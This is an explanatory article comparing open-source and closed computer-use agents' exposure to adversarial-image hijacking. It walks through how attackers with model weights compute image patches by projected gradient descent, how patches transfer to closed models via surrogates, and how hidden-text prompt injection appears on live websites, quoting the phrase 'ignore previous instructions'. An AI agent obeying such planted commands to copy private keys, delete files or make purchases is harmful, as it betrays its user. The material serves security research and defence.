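# Open-source and closed AI agents: what inspectability gives attackers and defenders

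## What is open in an open-source AI agent, and where the claim of greater risk comes from

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as clicks, keystrokes, commands or calls to other programs, and software carries them out. A computer-use agent does this on a desktop, in a browser or on a phone. It captures the screen, picks an action, performs it and captures the screen again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and ByteDance's Agent TARS, which work mainly through a browser or the computer's screen.

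An AI agent's screenshots can include adverts, posted photographs and downloaded wallpapers from strangers, and small changes to these images can make the agent act for an attacker instead of its user. Some developers publish everything in their agents down to the model's learned parameters, while others sell access and explain little. In September 2025, Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* reported that agents built on open-source AI are the most exposed to manipulated images. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which parts of an agent are open, and the term "open-source" doesn't make that clear.

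### One step of a computer-use agent

The study behind the article, *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), came mostly from the University of Oxford. Its formal description of an agent's parts is a good guide to what happens in a single step.

The step begins with a screenshot, a grid of pixels each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255. In many agents, a separate program called a screen parser then finds the buttons, text fields and pictures, draws a numbered box around each one and lists them in text. Aichberger and colleagues used parsers that anyone can download, which found 18 elements on a desktop and 62 on a social media page. Other agents have no parser, and the model outputs the screen coordinates to click.

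Software then resizes the picture to the dimensions the model accepts. This matters for security because resizing alters pixels, and an attacker's changes have to survive it. Attackers can also exploit the resizing itself. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* describes how researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits used automatic downscaling to slip malicious instructions into popular AI products.

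The resized picture goes to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and produces text. With it go the user's request, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a record of earlier steps and the parser's list. In the Oxford set-up this text alone ran to about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A part of the VLM called the vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can work with, and the language model writes out some reasoning, a plan and the next action. Slightly simplified, the whole step is

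*y = f_θ(p, q(s))*

where *s* is the screenshot with the parser's boxes drawn on it, *q* is the resizing, *p* is all the text, *f* is the VLM and *y* is what it writes. The θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set.

Finally, software has to find an action in *y* and execute it. It looks for an exact format, such as `keyboard.press("enter")`, and ignores text in any other form. In newer agents, the action can be a whole program. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open project of the same name from Alibaba. Its software takes one block of Python from the model's reply, checks the syntax and runs it. The block can mix clicks, shell commands, loops and conditions, so an attacker who hijacks one reply can do more than trigger a single click.

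OpenGCUA also shows that agents no longer depend on screenshots alone. The model can use an accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons and fields in a window, or rely on the output of the last command without requesting a screenshot. Using fewer screenshots probably gives attackers fewer chances to manipulate the agent with an image, but the text it reads instead can also contain planted instructions.

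### What a developer can publish

Each of these parts can be public or secret independently of the others.

Agent code, which developers usually call a harness or scaffold, is the software around the model that captures the screen, builds the prompt, parses the output and executes the actions. Publishing it reveals the action format and any resizing done on the user's machine, but not what a provider's servers do to the screenshot after it arrives. A developer who releases a model for others to run has to release the image preprocessing too, because nobody could run the model correctly without it.

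The system prompt is not always published with the code, though it can matter as much. OpenGCUA publishes its prompts. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenGCUA* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, the rule that the agent must ask before a purchase or a deletion exists only as an instruction in the system prompt. No code enforces it, and the developers advise people to run the agent only on a machine whose contents they are willing to lose. An attacker can learn from this that persuading the model is enough to get past the rule, while a careful user can learn to keep the agent away from anything valuable.

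A developer can also release a model's weights and, separately, the data used to train it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same distinction between open weights and open source, meaning public source code, and notes that some models, such as Moonshot's Kimi, can be both. Training data is released less often. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research platform of the same name that does include it, with 1.26 million examples converted from nine public datasets and 82,000 samples recorded from GPT-5.5 and two Qwen models at work.

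An open-source agent, in the sense used here, is an agent whose software is public. That leaves open which model it calls.

| Combination | Example, late 2026 | What outsiders can inspect | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code, open weights | CUA-Lite's agent code running UI-Venus-2-9B | Agent code, image preprocessing, weights | Possibly the model's training data |
| Open code, closed model | OpenGCUA's agent code running GPT-6 Astra | Agent code, system prompt, action format | Weights, vision encoder, processing on the provider's servers |
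| Closed product | OpenAI's own computer-use system for GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour, and whatever the vendor documents | Weights, full prompts, agent code, records of runs |

The same software can sit in two rows. Garg (2026) announced Cline Desktop in September, an open-source app that can run a local model or connect to more than 50 outside providers. Whether Cline is exposed to an attack that needs the weights depends on which model the user has selected at the time.

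Some cases also don't fit neatly into one row. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on data-science work, includes agents that use an open model to locate things on the screen and the closed GPT-4o for planning. An attacker can study the open model in full, but not GPT-4o. An open-weight model also remains open when someone rents access to it. The experiments in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used Kimi K3 through a programming interface, as they would a closed model, but an attacker could still download the weights and prepare an attack on their own machines.

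Somebody who installs an open-source agent for serious work has good reason to connect it to a closed model, as in the middle row, because the best closed models perform better. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured 59.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight model they ran, against 78.7% for Claude Opus 5. Open-weight models also trail on the harder tasks of its successor, OSWorld-v2. With OpenGCUA's code, Kimi K3 fully completed 22.0% of the offline tasks there, compared with 46.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

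Outsiders often know very little about closed products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a weakness in one model family could affect many closed products at once.

### Degrees of access, and what counts as a success

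Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, a black-box attacker can observe only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows some parts of the system but not others. Because "grey-box" doesn't specify which parts, it helps to check what a study means by it. Aichberger and colleagues use the term for conditions in which the user's request, the screen layout or the parser is new to the attack, but their attacker still has the VLM's weights. An attacker who had read all the agent code but had no weights would also be grey-box, and would find it far harder to compute an adversarial image.

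An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows, for every pixel, which direction of change makes a chosen output more likely. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. The result is an adversarial image, which is altered so that a model misreads it in the way the attacker wants, often with no change that a person would notice. The United Nations University explains that the aim is to make the neural network misinterpret the image, which is different from hiding data in it for somebody to extract later.

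Prompt injection is the broader and cruder danger. An attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A line of text on a web page is enough, and writing it takes no mathematics or access to the model's weights. An adversarial image can make an agent carry out the same order, but the skills and access needed for the two attacks are very different.

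Studies of both usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the study's definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between ASRs are meaningless because the studies differ in what they count as a success, which attacks they try, or how they add up the attempts. How attempts are added up can affect the ASR more than the other two differences. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, a study that allows ten tries and counts one or more successes as a single success will report an ASR of about 65%.

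Their paper concerns attempts to get harmful answers from models, but the argument also applies to hijacked agents. Aichberger and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the model's output matches the malicious program exactly. A looser study might count any click on a planted link, so the two success rates would not measure the same thing. Rates are also hard to compare when researchers have different access to each model. Suppose they attack an open-weight model using its weights and a closed model using images prepared elsewhere, and the open model fails more often. The gap reflects the advantage of having the weights and perhaps also a difference in robustness, but the researchers cannot separate the two effects from the failure rates alone.

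### The claim of September 2025

Scientific American explained that attackers modify pixels according to how the model inside the agent processes visual data. The article described agents built with open-source AI systems as "most vulnerable" because anyone who wants to plant a malicious patch can evaluate exactly how that processing works. Lukas Aichberger, the study's lead author, said the team had to "have access to the language model that is used inside the agent" to design an attack that works on several open-source models.

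That describes what the researchers needed, which is a weaker claim than the article's comparison. All the VLMs in their experiments belonged to the open-weight Llama 3.2 series, so the study did not compare open models with closed ones. Open weights made it possible to attack a given model, but the same image did not work on every open-weight model. An image computed for three Llama models failed on a fourth, whose weights were also public, because the team had left that model out of the computation.

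The article also included a counterpoint from Alasdair Paren, a co-author. "A lot of companies want security through obscurity," he said, adding that a system's vulnerabilities are hard to point out unless people know how it works. According to the article, closed models could still be vulnerable, and nobody knew of such an attack outside an experiment.

The Oxford attack uses gradients, which are computed from a model's weights, but some news coverage attributed the greater risk to public code. Gülen (2025) wrote in Dataconomy's *AI agents can be controlled by malicious commands hidden in images* that open-source models are especially vulnerable because attackers "can study their code". PetaPixel's *Seemingly Harmless Photos Could Be Used to Hack AI Agents* (2025) put the greatest risk where "the code is available for anyone to study". Scientific American had already defined open-source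 systems as ones that let users see and modify the underlying code. Reading all of OpenGCUA's code would not enable an attacker to compute gradients for GPT-6 Astra. The code does help in other ways, notably by showing the exact format a malicious command must take, which an attacker without the code would have to find out some other way.

Because of this confusion, a company that keeps its agent code private but builds on a downloadable VLM may believe its agent is closed, even though attackers can download the model, which is the part they need for this attack. A volunteer project that publishes its code but uses a closed model may seem more exposed, although attackers can't download its model.

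CBS News reports a separate danger under the same heading of open-weight vulnerability: people who download a model can strip out its safeguards and use it to do harm. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", slang for models altered in this way. The person running such a model is the wrongdoer, whereas in a hijacking that person is the victim of a third party who never touches the computer. We can therefore infer little about one danger from evidence about the other.

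What remains of the claim, once one has sorted out the terms, is really three questions, and they need different evidence.

Access to a particular VLM's weights surely makes it easier to craft an adversarial image against it, since the standard method starts from the weights. It is less obvious how much this adds to an attacker's total power, because plain prompt injection works without any such access.

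An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can use an open model to compute an attack image that may also work on the closed one, or can send the closed system many inputs and learn from the replies. Calling open-source agents "most vulnerable" compares them with closed ones, so the claim depends on how often these attacks succeed on closed systems.

Openness may also help defenders. Adel Bibi, another of the Oxford authors, told Scientific American that researchers could retrain models on stronger versions of the malicious patches to make the models robust. A closed developer can do the same with its own models, so the case for openness depends on outsiders finding or fixing problems that the developer would not. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made that case in a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, which said that open models "allow vulnerabilities to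 be discovered and remediated". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models are closed, disagreed within days. He thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

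## How an attacker who has the weights computes an image that hijacks an agent

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will make the model write a chosen text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* traces the idea to 2014, when researchers made an image classifier label a set of photographs all as ostriches by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. With a computer-use agent, the chosen text can be a command that software executes.

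### Why the gradient is worth so much

A toy model shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A higher score makes the model more likely to write the word the attacker wants. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, so no single pixel can change the score much.

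The attacker may change each number in the image by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Seip and Hein (2026) used the same limit in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* and judged that people either miss such a change or take the picture for a low-quality one.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score upwards, and together they move it by

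*150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7*

An attacker without the weights has to guess the signs. About half the guesses will be wrong and cancel most of the others, much as heads and tails nearly balance over many coin tosses. The amount left over typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

*√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012*

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model writes the attacker's word, the attacker who has the weights multiplies those odds by about 110, while the attacker without them changes the odds by about 1%. With changes to the image of the same size, knowing the weights lets an attacker move the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far.

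This ratio, the attacker's advantage over guessing, doesn't depend on the size of the weights or of the permitted change, but the calculation assumes that all the weights are equally large. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the advantage falls to about 310. It also falls when the attacker controls only part of the picture. An attacker who controls a seventh of the values can move the score by 0.67 by choosing the right signs, which roughly doubles the odds. The advantage is then about 147.

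A real VLM computes something more complex than a single weighted sum, so attackers use its gradient in place of the toy's weights. The gradient changes as the pixels change, so they adjust the image in small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Because they have the model's weights, they can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, which takes only a few times as long as running the model normally.

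Outsiders can sometimes do better than guess at random. If a system showed them the score, they could change one value at a time and see how the score changed, although they would need about 150,000 tries to work out all the toy model's weights.

NVIDIA tested this on PaliGemma 2, an open VLM, using an image of a red traffic light and the question of whether to stop or go. After four steps of the calculation, the model still scored "stop" above "go", at 13.1 to 11.8. By the eighth step "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and by the twentieth by 13.7 to 5.6. These scores are logarithmic, so by then "go" was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", which the designer of a system that expects "stop" or "go" might not have planned for.

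### From one word to a whole command

To hijack an agent, the attacker needs a complete instruction in the exact format that the agent code executes. Aichberger and colleagues chose a 33-token instruction that made the computer fill its memory with junk and a 52-token instruction that opened a pornographic website. They used the whole instruction as the target output because, in their experience, an agent only nudged towards a malicious goal often failed to write a working program for it.

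In the notation from the previous section, the model writes *y = f_θ(p, q(s))* when it receives the text *p* and the resized screenshot *q(s)*. The attacker adds a change δ to the screenshot and tries to

*minimise over δ: L( f_θ(p, q(s + δ)), y′ )*

where y′ is the text the attacker wants. Each value of δ must lie between −ε and +ε inside the patch and must be zero everywhere else on the screen. The loss *L* measures how far the model is from writing y′. To compute it, the attacker takes the probability that the model gives to each token of y′ when the earlier tokens are already in place, and adds up the negative logarithms. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to write the target.

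Aichberger and colleagues searched for δ with projected gradient descent, the standard method for this kind of problem. At each step, software runs the model on the current image, computes the gradient of the loss and moves the pixel values slightly in the direction that reduces the loss (the "descent"). The new image may violate the constraints, so the software then corrects it (the "projection"). It undoes any change outside the patch, rounds the values to whole numbers, trims changes larger than ε and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

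The screen parser is one of two parts of the agent that get in the way of this calculation. It either draws a box around something or does not, so there is no slope for the method to follow. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser once on the unaltered screenshot and treated its boxes and descriptions as fixed. An attacker can't change the pixels of the boxes the parser draws over the picture, so they put the patch in an area without boxes. On the social media page, the site decides where an image appears, so they swapped the picture for another one whenever the parser put a box on it.

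The altered patch could still have changed the parser's output, and so the text that the model received. The researchers therefore reran the parser at regular intervals and planned to return to an earlier version of the patch if the output had changed. They never had to, probably because the changes to the patch were so small.

Resizing was the other obstacle, because the usual software for it does not pass gradients back to the original pixels. The researchers replaced it with a close approximation that does, so they could account for how resizing blends neighbouring pixels and compute changes that still worked afterwards. Both solutions relied on knowing the agent's parts, which let the researchers run the same parser as the victim and imitate its resizing.

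### What the Oxford patches could do

The researchers ran the experiments in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks for agents that operate Windows. They placed the patch in the middle of a desktop wallpaper or in a post on the social network Bluesky, and it covered about one seventh of the screen. In most experiments, the agent used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The researchers computed patches with 12 user requests and 12 screenshots for each setting, and kept another 12 of each for testing.

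The researchers first computed each patch for a single request and a single screen. Each patch worked every time in the situation it was made for. With new requests, the patches worked in 57 to 100% of cases when the model always picked its most likely next token (greedy decoding). They never worked on new screens, so they are of little use to an attacker, who can't know how a stranger has arranged the icons on a desktop.

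The researchers then computed "universal" patches that had to work for every combination of the 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the two settings and the two malicious instructions. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

| What was new to the universal patch | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
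|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
| Request and screen | 100% | 75–90% |
| Request, screen and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Request and screen, with the patch met after several steps (Bluesky only) | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The columns differ because the computation stopped once the model gave every token of the target a probability above 99%. This guaranteed that greedy decoding would produce the whole instruction, but at temperature 1 the model has to draw the right token 33 or 52 times in a row. If each draw succeeded exactly 99% of the time, the whole instruction would appear in 72% or 59% of attempts, respectively. The measured rates were 90 to 93%, so most tokens had ended up with probabilities well above 99%.

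The test in the last row is closer to real use. The researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky and started it from an empty desktop, so it first had to open a browser and find the site. When the patch appeared, the model's input therefore included a record of several earlier steps, which the researchers had not used when computing the patch. Success on new screens fell to 67% for the memory attack and 42% for the website attack.

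Some conditions still favoured the attacker in all these tests. No desktop icon covered the patch, and the altered post came first in the Bluesky feed.

More general patches take more computation. The single-screen patches took 600 steps for the desktop and 3,000 for Bluesky. The universal ones took 20,000 and 28,000, with eight examples per step. A patch for three versions of Llama at once took about 74,000 steps. The whole project ran on one machine with eight high-end graphics processors, which is expensive for an individual but not for an organised group.

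The patch computed for three models succeeded on all of them, every time with greedy decoding and at least nine times in ten at temperature 1. It made the malicious instruction only slightly more likely on a fourth model that the team had left out of the computation, the 90-billion-parameter Llama before instruction training. The instruction-trained version of that model was one of the three. Because the image and the desktop screens were the same in both cases, the difference is direct evidence of what an attacker gains from access to the weights. But with only one patch and one left-out model, it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

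### From the model's text to a changed computer

The Oxford success rates describe only the text the model wrote. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked what happened to the computer. They attacked agents running on five open-weight models and computed each patch with the weights of the model it targeted.

The researchers tested 15 malicious goals, including copying the user's private key, adding a line to a configuration file and deleting a folder of notes. They put the patches on two web pages they controlled, a GitHub project page and a copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. Combining each goal with each page and each of four harmless user tasks gave 120 cases per model and 600 in total.

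| Model | Model's text contained the malicious command | Agent code accepted it as an action | The machine changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The last two columns both come from live runs, so a drop between them can be read as attacks that failed at the later step. The first column is less clear. Liu and colleagues describe it in their main text as an offline measurement, made before the patch went onto a web page, but in their appendix they define it as a count over live runs. If it was offline, the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% has at least two possible causes. The agent code may have rejected some commands, and in other runs the model may never have written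 the command because the browser had cropped or compressed the patch.

The overall success rate was 20.3%, but Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, and the rate for the other four models together was 11.5%. The patch made UI-TARS-1.5-7B produce the intended text every time, but in live runs the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself and never carried out the command. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page. In these cases the agent's limited ability protected the user, and a more capable agent might well have carried out the command.

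When an attack succeeded, the user might not have noticed. In one run the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and went back to installing the program the user had asked for. But all four harmless tasks in the study required a terminal, so the malicious command was only a small departure from what the agent was doing. An agent comparing hotel prices might be harder to divert.

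The attackers used the public weights to compute the gradient and the published agent code to learn which text would count as a command. Because they could run the entire agent on their own machines, they could see whether the command had worked and where it had failed. Someone attacking an open-source agent that calls a closed model could still test the attack, but they would have to pay for each run and the provider might notice.

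Intel Labs had already made a UI-TARS model execute a command at the Intel Vision event in 2025. *Intel Labs Open Sources Adversarial Image Injection to Evaluate Risks*, by Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues, describes the demonstration. When a user asked the agent about the weather in Portland, an altered image on the screen made it print a message at the command line announcing a hack. The team used an earlier model, UI-TARS-7B, and gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't contradict the zero in the table, but it is a reason not to take that zero as proof that UI-TARS agents are safe.

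Intel Labs released its code so other researchers could confirm the problem and work on countermeasures. The example targets the smallest UI-TARS model, which fits in the memory of a single device, and Cornelius and colleagues write that the attack works on larger ones given enough memory. The release makes it easier for defenders to test their own agents and for attackers to target them.

### When the attacker can't choose where the image appears

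A patch can fail because it is in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues tested a patch at the position it was trained for and at eight positions around it. It produced the malicious text in 11 of 12 attempts at the trained position and in none of the 96 attempts elsewhere. NVIDIA reports the same weakness in simple patches. It describes the usual remedy as moving, rotating and brightening the image at random during the computation, so that the patch works under all those conditions.

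Moving the image around is not enough when the output the attacker needs changes with the image's position. To click on a product in a web shop, an agent must write the product's coordinates or label, which depend on where the shop displays it. A patch computed to produce "click item 3" is useless when the attacker's product is item 5. Two studies from 2026 found different ways to solve this problem, and both needed the weights.

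Seip and Hein targeted the model's attention scores, which control how much each part of the input counts when the model writes the next token, rather than any particular output. They altered a product photo so that as much as possible of the model's attention to the screen went to that photo and as little as possible to competing products. An outsider can't do this calculation directly on a closed model, because the attention scores stay on the provider's servers.

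They tested the photos in a mock shop that showed five products at a time. They tried the altered photo in every position, alongside products that had not been used to compute it. Four open-weight models chose the product with the altered photo in 83.7% of cases on average, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, where each picture was smaller and came with prices and ratings, the averages were 50.5% and 11.2%. Being steered to the wrong T-shirt is less serious than losing a private key, but it is harder to detect because the user did ask the agent to buy a product.

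This study also indicates how much the weights help an attacker. When Seip and Hein wrote an instruction on the product's photo telling the models to choose it, the models did so in 35.5% of cases. The computed image was more than twice as effective, and a shopper would barely notice the changes to it, unlike the text. However, the researchers tried only one short instruction, and a determined attacker would try many.

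An attacker doesn't always need the exact weights of the victim's model, because companies often take an open-weight model and train it further. Seip and Hein computed images on two original models and tried them on four such derivatives. The attack worked about as well on three of the derivatives as on the original. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the success rate fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above the rate for an unaltered photo. A company that keeps its own version secret may therefore gain little protection if the original is public.

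An image computed using three open models had little effect on two small closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. However, *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) reports that image changes computed using open image encoders altered what GPT-4o perceived in 65.8% of cases.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a specific output as the target but updated it as the page changed. The software built many versions of a page, with the attacker's picture in different positions and next to different competitors. For each version, it worked out which label the agent would give the picture and set the target accordingly.

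Han and colleagues also made more use of the agent code than the other teams. An agent typically writes some reasoning before its action, and the code discards the reasoning. The team analysed the code automatically to find which parts of the model's reply would reach the browser, then computed the image to control only those parts. The reasoning could vary as long as the final label was the one the attacker chose. This cut the number of tokens they had to control by 87.4%.

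An attack counted as a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The images succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method tested. That earlier method also used the weights, but it aimed for one fixed label, so most of the difference probably comes from modelling the page and the agent code. In tests that continued to the end of the task, one agent completed the attacker's purchase, booking or selection in 86.9% of cases.

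The 91.9% is a best case because, although the requests were new, the versions of the page were ones the researchers had used to compute the images. Most of the models were also a few years old, including LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and the attack succeeded less often on sites for home services, which show smaller pictures. Even so, these results suggest that shifting page layouts won't protect an open agent, because an attacker who has the weights and the code can simulate the shifts in advance.

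### Evidence from outside experiments

In September 2025, Scientific American reported that nobody knew of such an attack outside an experiment. Security companies have since searched the web for material that targets AI agents, and the material they describe is text.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two of these searches. Google examined a repository that grows by two to three billion crawled pages a month, and Forcepoint, a security company, looked for attacks on publicly accessible sites. Both found instructions hidden from human readers, for example in text shrunk to a single pixel or made almost transparent. Some were pranks, and others were attempts to delete files or send payments. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks,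 has also reported instructions embedded in live websites.

These searches could easily have missed computed images. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a computed image contains no phrase to match. Google left out social media, where Aichberger and colleagues expected such images to spread. The searches are therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use adversarial images, though they are good evidence that attackers use hidden text.

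News reports of malicious images can also be misleading on this point. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (July 2026) covered InkJect, an attack that the security company DeepKeep said had worked on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one test, a picture in a public code repository led a model to add a hidden administrator login to a website. This was a demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks. The picture contained readable instructions, in white letters on a white background or at a distorted angle, so DeepKeep's researchers didn't need gradients or weights to make it.

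## Using open models to attack closed ones

An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can compute an image on an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the closed one. If the image works on a model that wasn't used to compute it, the attack has transferred. Attackers often use an ensemble of several surrogates, hoping that an image that fools all of them will also fool the closed model.

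If transfer works well, secret weights offer little protection while similar models are public. The provider also gets no warning, because an attacker can prepare the image offline on a surrogate instead of probing the closed system with repeated queries that leave traces in its logs.

### How much the models need to have in common

In the toy model from the previous section, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could move the score by 4.7. Suppose the attacker knows only a surrogate's signs, and 55% of them match the victim's. The mismatches cancel most of the matches, which leaves a tenth of the full effect:

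*(0.55 − 0.45) × 4.7 ≈ 0.47*

This raises the odds of the attacker's word by about 60%, which is far more than random guessing achieves but far less than an attacker could achieve with access to the victim model's weights.

An attacker does better with five surrogates than with one. If each surrogate matches the victim at 55% of the values, and their mismatches are independent, the majority will match at 59%. Following the majority then moves the score by 0.88, which raises the odds by a factor of 2.4. But an ensemble only helps if the surrogates already resemble the victim. If they have nothing in common with it, each will match at only 50% of the values, and so will the majority, no matter how many surrogates the attacker adds.

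### The failures of 2024

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, computed image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. They used more than 40 open-weight VLMs and found that jailbreaks computed on one model rarely worked on another. Hijacking an agent is a different goal, but the calculation is much the same.

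Every image jailbroke the model whose weights the team had used to compute it, within about 500 optimization steps. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image computed on an ensemble of eight models jailbroke all eight about as quickly as an image computed on a single model jailbroke that model, but it failed on every model outside the ensemble.

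The exceptions were four VLMs that had started from identical weights and learned from overlapping data. The researchers computed an attack image on one and tested it on the other three. Claude 3 Opus graded how harmful and useful the answers were. The image raised the grade on those three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed on.

Further training weakened the effect. A model trained for three passes through its data instead of one scored about 40% with the image, not far above the 30% it scored without any attack. When the team used eight closely related models as surrogates, on most targets the image worked almost as well as a direct attack, but it still failed on a related model trained in two stages instead of one.

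An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to produce a transfer attack on VLMs despite serious efforts, though they didn't claim that such attacks are impossible. The Oxford patch also failed on a fourth Llama model.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks computed on the same family of VLMs did transfer, especially between models with related language models. The paper's explanation is that VLMs all learn from the same human language, but each turns a picture into vectors in its own internal format. An image that exploits the quirks of one format may therefore have no effect in another.

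### Patches against web agents

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested attack transfer inside an agent. It used SeeAct, open-source software that prompts a VLM to describe the next action and then match it to an element on the web page. The attacker is a merchant or advertiser who controls one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trusted site. To keep the picture looking natural, the team redrew it with an image generator and limited further changes to its darkest pixels.

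The test covered 163 tasks on saved screenshots of real websites. An attack succeeded only if the agent chose both the attacker's action and the exact element, such as a particular button. The last column gives the results when the researchers simply wrote the attacker's instruction in the same space.

| Model running SeeAct | Patch computed with this model's weights | Patch computed on a different open model | Instruction in plain text |
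|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.4% | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 70.2% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 97.2% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.6% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | not possible | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not possible | 13.2% | 5.5% |

For the four open models, the average attack success rate falls from 88.4% with the target's own weights to 10.3% with another model's. The models, agent and tasks are the same in both columns, so this is good evidence of how much the weights help an attacker who uses this method. The two closed models average 10.8%, so they were no harder to attack than the open models once the attacker had to rely on a surrogate.

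The computed patch also had little advantage over a written instruction when the attacker lacked the weights, and on GPT-5.4 the written instruction worked more often. The patch is harder to notice, though. When 30 people compared it with screenshots from five other attacks and chose the one that looked malicious, they picked the patch in 22 of 300 comparisons.

These figures don't set an upper limit on transfer, because each patch came from a single surrogate. Dai and colleagues also attribute the low rates to a trade-off between transfer and a natural appearance. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting near-perfect transfer across 19 models for visible icons placed on screenshots. Dai and colleagues suggest that attackers might reach closed models by targeting the features of public image encoders instead of a VLM's output. Other researchers have had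 much more success with this approach.

### Why exact outputs transfer badly

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier image jailbreaks worked on only one model. The usual loss rewards a single sequence of tokens, although many other wordings would serve the attacker equally well. When they plotted this loss for small changes to an image, they found a jagged surface with scattered low points. An image in one of these narrow dips has probably overfitted to accidental details of the surrogate, and another model is unlikely to have a dip in the same place.

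The team randomly rotated, resized and shifted the image while computing it, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Shapes resembling letters then appeared in the image, and the researchers think these shapes transfer between models because most VLMs learn to recognise text. The team also replaced the loss with one that rewards any output close in meaning to the target.

The attack rarely worked on a model other than the surrogate unless both changes were made. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL-7B, and one test used AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. With the new loss alone, the image succeeded on 63.3% of requests to the surrogate but only 2.3% of requests to its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. With only the changes to the image, the rates were 57.7% and 2.9%. With both, they were 72.7% and 35.8%. The demand for exact wording therefore only partly explains why earlier images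 overfitted.

These results weaken the 2024 conclusion, since an image computed on one surrogate did transfer to several unrelated open models. The effect on closed models was modest. Three small ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, complied with an average of 32.3% of requests under attack, compared with 20.0% without an attack. The attack also rewords the request, so the image may not account for the whole difference.

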